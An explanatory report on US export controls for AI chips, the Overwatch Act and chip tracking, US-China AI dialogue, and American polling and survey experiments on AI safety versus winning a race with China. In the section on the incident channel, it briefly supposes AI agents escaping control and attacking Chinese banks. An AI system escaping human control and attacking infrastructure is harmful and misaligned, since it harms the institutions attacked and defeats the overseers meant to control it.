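Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 export limits. The chip was weak for training models, but it had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running them. Running models became more important with systems such as R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A limit based on processing alone therefore missed some of what made the H20 useful.

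#### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during his last week in office, Biden extended the controls to most of the world. His Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them, and all other countries faced caps. The rule was meant to keep Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. Biden also required licenses to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. This requirement fit both the argument about competition with China and the argument about AI risk, because a stolen model could help a rival government or a terrorist.

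The Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Officials said the rule would stifle American innovation and insult friendly countries by treating them as second-class. It remained in law until a new regulation rescinded it in November 2026, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

#### Two reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. On 8 December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's performance score, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

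Neither theory of competition explains these payments. A 25 percent charge doesn't reduce any help H200 chips would give China's military, and it makes the chips less attractive to the Chinese buyers that the sales are supposed to keep dependent.

The Commerce Department turned the H200 decision into a general policy in January 2026. Officials would consider export applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second. Sellers had to show that American customers had enough supply, and could send China no more than half as many of a given chip as they had sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so bringing them to the United States for testing also let the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

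The supply conditions came from supporters of denying China advanced chips. The Senate passed Banks's GAIN Act in 2025, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before exporters could offer them to China. Banks said in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) that the administration built the core of that idea into its January policy.

In nine months, the same administration restricted exports of the H20 chip, allowed them again and approved exports of a far stronger chip, while talking throughout about winning the race with China. The competition argument can't explain the change in direction, because people on both sides of the decision used that argument.

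### Congress steps in

Until late 2026 the controls had a large gap. They covered shipments of chips, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet from a data center in another country.

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, was a major buyer of Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into firms they suspected of diverting chips to China, according to a CNN report summarized in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

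On 16 November the administration issued a rule restricting exports to overseas data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips, because officials see a higher risk that chips sold there will end up in China. Wang (2026) points out in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule leaves Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

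The Commerce Department, which Lutnick heads, seemed to distance itself from the rule, saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Earlier that month, in the White House Situation Room, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick over chip sales. Trump's cabinet, like Congress, is therefore divided over whether to sell chips to China or deny them.

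Republicans and Democrats sounded similar when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that "our national security was jeopardized". Warren, a Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk, and asked "why our government let him do that".

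#### The defense bill

That same day Scott agreed to let three chip bills into the annual defense bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors try to attach measures that might not pass alone.

House and Senate negotiators released the final text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe its main provisions on chips:

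- The AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.
- Companies would have to track their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, said negotiators had softened it but that it would still block several important tools China can buy now.
- The Commerce Department would have to require licenses for remote access to AI chips.

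The House could vote on the bill as early as that week. It would then need the Senate's approval and Trump's signature.

Not every Republican liked the plan. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should protect American technology without harming the chip industry. Beijing had already denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains in July, when they first entered the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Because the measures were in the bill by then, the Megaspeed scandal can't have started this effort, though it added momentum.

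The Overwatch Act is less drastic than it sounds. Trump already bars Blackwell sales to China, and Banks presents his act as support for that policy. The H200 would stay on sale, but the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports of such chips won't reduce American supply or give unauthorized users remote access. Officials would also have to license each export separately.

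The main change is that for 18 months Trump could not offer Blackwell chips to Xi Jinping in a trade deal. But Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so by mid-2028 Blackwell will be an older product, as the H200 was when Trump allowed its sale to China. In practice, Congress has taken a middle position between the two camps by keeping the best chips from China and allowing some sales of older ones.

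#### How to find a chip

Supporters of chip tracking often propose a simple test in which a trusted server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Light needs about 29 milliseconds to go from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing and back, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in Beijing.

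A slow reply to the test proves little, because the network may be busy. A chip can also be where its owner says it is while a customer in Shanghai uses it over the internet, so tracking works only alongside rules on remote access.

### Hawks and safety advocates

Chip controls have supporters besides China hawks. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns for AI safeguards, has lobbied against chip sales to China. People worried about AI risk also helped shape the first controls in 2022.

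Some safety advocates share Amodei's hope that a longer lead will give American developers time to make their systems safe. Others think fewer frontier developers would be easier to regulate, and that a treaty would be easier to negotiate if it had to bind five companies rather than fifty. Hawks support chip tracking because they want to catch smugglers. Safety advocates may also want it as a tool for a future agreement on large training runs, which governments couldn't check without knowing where the chips are.

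These allies have different long-term goals. Banks's GAIN Act would have given American companies first access to the chips that China couldn't buy, which suits hawks but doesn't help people who think those companies are already moving too fast. The Overwatch Act also orders the Commerce Department to write an "American Super Intelligence Victory Strategy", using the administration's new name for AI. A safety advocate might one day support lifting the controls in return for verified limits on both countries, but a hawk who expects to win has little reason to agree to that. Anyone who thinks mistrust is the main danger in a race has grounds to oppose the controls now, because Beijing resents them.

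The alliance has had more success with chips than safety advocates have had with rules for developers. The chip measures got into the defense bill, while proposals to make AI developers test their models for catastrophic risks had stalled. One likely reason is that chip controls mainly burden China and a few chip companies, while testing rules would burden every leading American developer, and opponents could argue that such rules help China.

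### Talking to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended in 2021 that the United States seek such a commitment.

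The next agreement came from Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI two weeks earlier. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion excluded chip controls. Senate Democrats were less willing to separate the two subjects. Three days later, Warren, Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

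Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The two governments may therefore have left with different ideas of what else they had agreed.

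#### What happened in November

Both governments promised another exchange in November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". According to a Reuters report, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

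Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new rule on overseas data centers. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but that phrase is vague. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the Dialogue.

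As worded, the military commitment goes further than the 2024 one because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. But the word "involved" is vague. It applies both to an officer who checks every target on a computer's list and to one who approves the list after a few seconds. Bessent also described the commitment in a television interview, which is weaker than a text signed by both governments.

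#### The case for talking

The two countries can benefit from an incident channel without trusting each other. If AI agents from an American company escaped control and attacked Chinese banks, officials in Beijing who had received no warning might think the American government had ordered the attack. Washington would have a selfish reason to tell them the truth quickly, as would Beijing if the agents were Chinese. Bessent made this argument when he said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

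There is a Cold War precedent for an emergency channel between rivals. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the following year and went on competing for decades. Such a channel doesn't require either country to give up its lead, so politicians who put competition first can support it too.

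#### The case against

Critics can reply that the channel barely exists. Berkowitz noted in September that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements still didn't cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government can also refuse to answer. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

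A second worry is that China will exploit the talks. It could offer to discuss safety in return for access to chips. This fear has some basis, since Chinese officials brought up American restrictions in Geneva. But so far Washington hasn't made that trade. It kept chip controls out of the September proposal and tightened them just before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still met Trump. China could also learn from American testing methods how to build better models, though that depends on what officials share. A method for checking whether a model will help someone build a weapon is useful to both countries, but details of how an American model works could help a competitor.

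Talks could also give politicians an excuse to do nothing at home. A channel with Beijing may limit the damage after an AI system escapes control, but it does not prevent the escape. That would take rules for developers, which Trump was reluctant to add even as he agreed to the channel.

The agreement is also fragile. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could strain relations. If Congress passes the defense bill, Xi will have to decide whether to keep talking about AI safety while American law denies his country the best chips.

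## What the public says in opinion polls

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times, and the results seem to conflict. Most Americans think winning the AI race should be a top national priority, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). But most voters would accept stricter rules even if the country lost its lead to China, as Swartz reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

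RAND, a research institute, and Tom Swartz of the polling firm Change Research reached different conclusions mainly because they asked different questions. RAND asked how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. People can answer "very" without giving anything up. Change Research asked about a trade-off between stricter rules and that lead. Other pollsters have asked people to rate several goals one after another.

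### How much Americans want to lead

RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in the spring of 2025. It asked how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent answered 10, and 72 percent gave a score of at least 6. RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. Thirty-eight percent answered 10, and 72 percent again gave at least a 6.

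A year later, Americans seemed to care much less about leading in AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22 percent of respondents chose "extremely important," 21 percent "very important," 34 percent "somewhat important," 13 percent "not too important," and 9 percent "not at all important."

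Someone who gives a 6 out of 10 probably thinks that leading is somewhat important. RAND's 72 percent includes such people, and Pew's 43 percent leaves them out. If we add Pew's middle answer, we get 22 + 21 + 34 = 77 percent, which is close to RAND's figure. The comparison also works the other way round. Only 44 percent of RAND's respondents gave a 9 or a 10, almost the same as Pew's 43 percent. (RAND's table numbers the scores from 1 to 11, so the 10s are in the row marked 11.)

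The two scales don't match perfectly. Nobody knows what number people who answered "somewhat" to Pew would have given RAND, and 37 percent chose RAND's top answer while only 22 percent chose Pew's. Still, much of the apparent gap comes from the cutoff each organization used. The cutoff also affects which groups seem to care. On Pew's stricter count, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats want the country to lead. Including those who answered "somewhat important" raises the figures to 86 and 69 percent.

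RAND overstated its findings when it called leadership in AI a top priority for the public, because the two questions it relied on mentioned no other priority. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It inferred that worry about Chinese leadership comes from a wider rivalry with China rather than from fear of AI. If so, a poll question that mentions China partly measures what people think of China.

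Americans also disagree with most specialists about which country is ahead in AI. Chinese models were about three to six months behind American ones that spring, but 36 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that China was more advanced. Only 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were level, and a third weren't sure.

### Rating several goals

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults how important certain goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Roughly half gave those ratings to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with countries such as China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving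 too fast* (2026).

AP-NORC found about as much interest in competition as Pew did. Its "slightly fewer than half" is close to Pew's 43 percent, and both figures combine the answers "extremely" and "very". AP-NORC also found that other goals matter to many more people, which could not be learned from Pew's question about leadership.

The gap between human control and competition may overstate how much more people care about control. Almost nobody wants AI to escape human control, whereas reasonable people disagree about whether competing with other countries is worthwhile. Respondents could also call every goal extremely important without having to consider what the government would give up to achieve it.

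People who want AI under control don't all fear the same thing. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune, mentioned the *Terminator* films, but his biggest worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. Depending on which worry they address, politicians could write very different laws, such as job protections, controls on dangerous uses, or limits on how developers build AI.

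### Making people choose

Many Americans want both U.S. leadership in AI and rules to keep it safe. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, as Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. If Gallup asked everyone both questions, at least 59 percent must have given both answers, since the two figures add up to 159 percent.

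In a Gallup poll, 9 percent of respondents preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if it slowed AI development, and 9 percent opposed it.

These questions treat delay as the downside of caution, but people who think AI is moving too fast may see delay as a benefit. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent too slow. Gallup also asked about "maintaining" rules without saying which ones, and the word suggests that sensible rules already existed.

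Some pollsters mention China only as a reason to hurry. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful AI development, to manage potential risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose careful development. But the poll didn't tell voters that the country might lose its lead by being careful. Many people who want to stay ahead could have chosen careful development because they believed America could do both.

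The choice is harder when the pollster presents Chinese leadership as a possible result of regulation. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or strict regulation that might let China or another country take the lead in AI. Forty-three percent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33 percent said strict regulation was, and 23 percent weren't sure.

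That August, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59 percent of respondents favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25 percent favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. Neither option involved China. Regulation led by 34 points, compared with 10 in the Napolitan survey. Different pollsters asked the two questions five months apart, so we can't attribute the whole difference to China.

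America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort linked to former House speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same people its question twice. At first, 66 percent preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After a prompt about China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 percent still preferred limits and 33 percent preferred allowing rapid development. Only a randomized test could show how much of this sizable shift came from the prompt and how much from hearing the same question again.

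#### Why two polls disagreed

Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz reports that a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if that might mean losing the lead to China. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them.

The Politico Poll found no such majority that September. Public First, a London polling firm unconnected with the campaign group Public First Action, questioned 2,064 adults online from the 13th to the 15th. Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17 percent thought it almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable "to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk, according to Goddard's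 *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

The polls sampled different populations, but this probably makes their disagreement more puzzling. Change Research surveyed registered voters, while Public First surveyed all adults, including people who never vote. Nonvoters tend to be younger, and young people care least about American leadership, so Public First's sample should have been slightly more willing to let the United States fall behind.

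The date doesn't explain much either. By September the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which should have increased support for caution. But Trump rejected a slowdown on the first day of the Politico Poll, and some of his supporters may have followed him. Change Research had also found a majority of 2,299 voters in favor of stricter rules in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive globally. Support for rules in its surveys was therefore not a brief reaction to the news.

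The most likely explanation is the wording. Change Research asked about stricter rules, while Politico asked about slowing down as a policy in itself. A voter can want strict rules on privacy or on chatbots for children without wanting American researchers to work more slowly.

Another Politico question supports this explanation. Asked to choose between pausing AI development to reduce risks and continuing because advanced AI could bring major benefits, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. The same people answered both questions over the same three days, so neither the sample nor the date can explain the difference. A pause is also more drastic than a slowdown, so we might expect a slowdown to be more popular. The prospect of falling behind seems to have reduced support for caution.

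How pollsters treat undecided people can also matter. In the Napolitan survey, 43 percent thought light regulation was riskier, but leaving out those who weren't sure raises the share to 57 percent (43/76). Two pollsters could therefore find the same opinions, and one could report a majority while the other reports a divided public.

| Poll | Cautious choice | Cost or rival aim in the question | Result |
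|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% for, 9% against |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules | Slower development | 80% for, 9% for speed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development | Speed to stay ahead of China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation | Innovation | 59% for strict rules, 25% for minimal ones |
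| Politico, September 2026 | Pause | Benefits of advanced AI | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | Strict regulation | China might take the lead | 43% fear light rules more, 33% strict ones |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | China might take the lead | Majority for rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowdown | The country might fall behind | Split |

Caution got the most support when its only downside was a delay. But the questions differed in their wording as well as in whether they mentioned China. Fox found more support for caution than Rutgers did, even though Fox mentioned China, perhaps because "careful" is an attractive word and "strict regulation" sounds like more of a burden.

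These questions are also worded as if respondents believe the United States is ahead. Someone who believes China is already ahead may think regulation would do no further harm, or may want to hurry and catch up. A pollster could learn which by first asking people who they think is ahead.

### Party, sex and age

Republicans and Democrats differ much more over how worrying AI is than over whether it needs rules. The figures below come from Pew Research Center; Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026); YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); Vigers and Lall; and Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

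| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading in AI is extremely or very important (Pew) | 34% | 54% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 88% | 79% |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation (Fox News) | 83% | 77% |

Trump's voters favor caution about AI more than Trump does. In the Politico Poll, 60 percent of them saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters. Trump voters preferred pausing AI development to continuing it by 44 to 40 percent, as Landymore reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Harris voters preferred a pause by 58 to 28 percent.

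The parties disagree more about working with other countries. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Voters favored coordination by 51 to 49 percent, but six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. This party split matters for any agreement with China, though Fox's question didn't name it. When Gallup asked about developing AI with allies and friendly countries, only 19 percent of Republicans preferred to work independently.

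An agreement with Beijing would face distrust in both parties. America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats, didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. Voters who fear AI and would welcome a treaty may still oppose one that depends on China's compliance.

Half of the men in the Pew Research Center survey called U.S. leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 36 percent of women. Eighteen percent of men thought the United States was ahead, compared with 7 percent of women. In the December Fox News poll, women were more likely than men to favor careful development.

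Polls are mixed on whether younger people are more cautious about AI. Only 26 percent of adults under 30 told Pew that leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those 65 or over. Younger people were also more worried than older people in the AP-NORC poll and more likely to choose careful development in the December Fox News poll. In Fox's May poll, however, they seemed less cautious. Two-thirds of voters under 30 put protecting the public before promoting innovation, compared with 88 percent of those 65 or over, and the younger voters were less likely to think federal regulation of AI was urgent.

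This may be because many young people want AI to develop carefully but don't want the government in charge. In December, younger voters leaned towards letting the technology industry oversee its own products, while older voters preferred Congress. But Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust companies to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent in a year, with an especially large drop among adults under 30.

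### How opinion has changed

Americans already favored caution before DeepSeek released R1 and Trump returned to office. In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower and safer AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

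The wording favored that result, because the institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter worried about China could choose it for that reason alone.

The institute also asked how the United States should use its advantage in AI. Half of respondents wanted to use it to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing. Only 23 percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. In effect, half accepted the argument that the United States can use its lead to make AI safer, though the question left out how it could stop other countries.

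Since then, a party gap seems to have opened in how people feel about AI. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call its risks very serious. Between the two polls, Trump had made American dominance in AI his policy, which could plausibly explain the change because people often follow their own party's leaders. But the pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

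Voters' opinion of AI improved and then fell back between 2023 and 2026. When Napolitan News Service asked whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America, voters were almost evenly divided in June 2023. In July 2025, 48 percent said "good" and 28 percent said "bad", but by March 2026 each answer had 39 percent. That same month, an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found that 57 percent thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026).

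Other surveys also found that attitudes toward AI have worsened. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,152 adults in June, found that people used AI more and said they knew more about it than in 2025, but were less optimistic about its effects on jobs, productivity and the economy. In Rutgers surveys, the share of people who said AI made them angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

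None of this shows that Americans have become more willing to give up a lead over China. To measure that, a pollster would have to repeat the same trade-off question for several years. Change Research came closest by asking similar questions in 2025 and 2026, and majorities favored rules both times.

### Who paid for the question

The organization that pays for a poll can choose the questions, word some answers to sound more attractive than others and publish only the results that help its case. The poll may still be accurate, but it helps to know what the organization wanted.

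The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members could lose work to AI, paid for a survey released in March 2026. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported that more people supported AI safeguards and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The campaign called the subject "a vote-moving issue", but it lobbies Congress and has an interest in legislators believing that.

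*Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which also has an interest, reported that 55 percent of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19 percent were more excited about its potential growth. A senator in one of those races would notice that result. But the question contrasts risks with growth in general, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters would accept a weaker position against China.

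America's New Majority Project said, in a section on how to use its data, that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions on AI development". It also acknowledged that support for rapid development was still a minority position.

Gallup conducted its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the national commission that warned about China's progress in AI. The group had little reason to exaggerate support for rules that slow American developers, yet 80 percent of respondents wanted to keep such rules. Fox News, whose audience leans Republican, also found large majorities in favor of caution in polling done jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm.

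Caution came out ahead in polls commissioned by people who wanted AI rules, by people who didn't and by news organizations with no obvious stake in the result. Sponsorship may therefore explain why some majorities for caution are so large, but not why caution is consistently the more popular position.

### Whether people vote on it

People can have firm opinions about AI without considering them when they vote. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last among 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about in a September 2026 survey. The survey was conducted for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who supports AI safety rules and had lost a race for Congress after AI industry groups campaigned against him. The low ranking is more believable because it was unhelpful to the organization that commissioned the survey.

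Politicians can more easily ignore a large majority on an issue that few voters treat as a priority. An 80 percent majority for safety rules may have little influence if most of those people vote on prices or immigration, while companies that oppose the rules pay close attention. But polls that list AI as a separate issue can understate its importance, because someone who worries that AI will take her job or raise her electricity bill may choose "jobs" or "the cost of living" instead.

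Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Labow also found that only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, saw "real potential rewards" for whichever party could convince voters it had the right approach.

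#### The 2026 elections

AI was a newly prominent issue in the November midterms, which the Democrats won, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centers. AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026).

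Groups that wanted more safety rules did well in these elections, and the industry's campaign groups did poorly. These results don't show that voters chose candidates for their views on AI. Campaign groups can choose to support likely winners, and their advertisements needn't be about AI. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections. A voter who disliked Trump's economic policy, wanted to beat China and had never thought about superintelligence could have voted for the same Democrat as someone who wanted to ban it.

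Voters weighed in on data centers more directly, through ballot measures. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states, most of which went against the industry. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) says the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

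These results are better evidence than a poll of how much people care about the issue, because people took the trouble to vote and their votes had consequences. But the opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water and air pollution. A resident can want America to win the AI race and still want the data center built in another county. Someone worried about losing control of AI would vote the same way as a farmer worried about his water supply, so the vote totals don't show which concern motivated voters.

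The towns weren't typical either, because people are more likely to organize a vote where many of their neighbors already oppose a project. We therefore can't infer from the results how the whole country would have voted. Still, appeals to a national AI race, whether or not campaigners made them in each town, were not enough to win most of these votes. None of the votes was on whether the United States should accept safety rules that might let China catch up.

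## What survey experiments show

The poll by America's New Majority Project couldn't show how much its prompt about China reduced support for limits on AI, because everyone saw the prompt. In a survey experiment, the pollster would have shown it to a random half of the sample. The two halves would have differed only by chance in party, age and everything else, so any gap between their answers too large to be chance would have come from the prompt. A trade-off poll like the one Swartz reported can't measure this effect either, because it doesn't compare randomly chosen groups that received different arguments.

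In a survey experiment with 500 people per group and evenly divided opinion, two groups that read the same text can easily differ by up to six percentage points by chance.

### The arms-race experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early test of the China argument in 2018, for a research center at the University of Oxford now known as GovAI. Their 2,000 American respondents all read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. The others read one of three continuations, which GovAI's *Appendix B* reproduces:

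- The nationalist text said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk text warned that both countries might rush to use military AI they couldn't fully understand or control, and that an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that national competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
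- The common-humanity text gave the same warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or, with proper management, a force for good.

Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if it had to give up some advantages.

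| Text | Agree: invest more | Average score | Agree: cooperate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further text | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| War risk | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

The average scores treat "don't know" as an average answer, which is how GovAI (2019) handled it.

Only the war-risk text had a statistically significant effect, and only on military investment. The nationalist text did not increase support for investment, which was, if anything, slightly lower among people who read it.

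GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the war-risk text reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, from 49 to 46 percent, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. The 27 percent is the percentage fall in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45 (calculated before rounding), and it depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5 percent.

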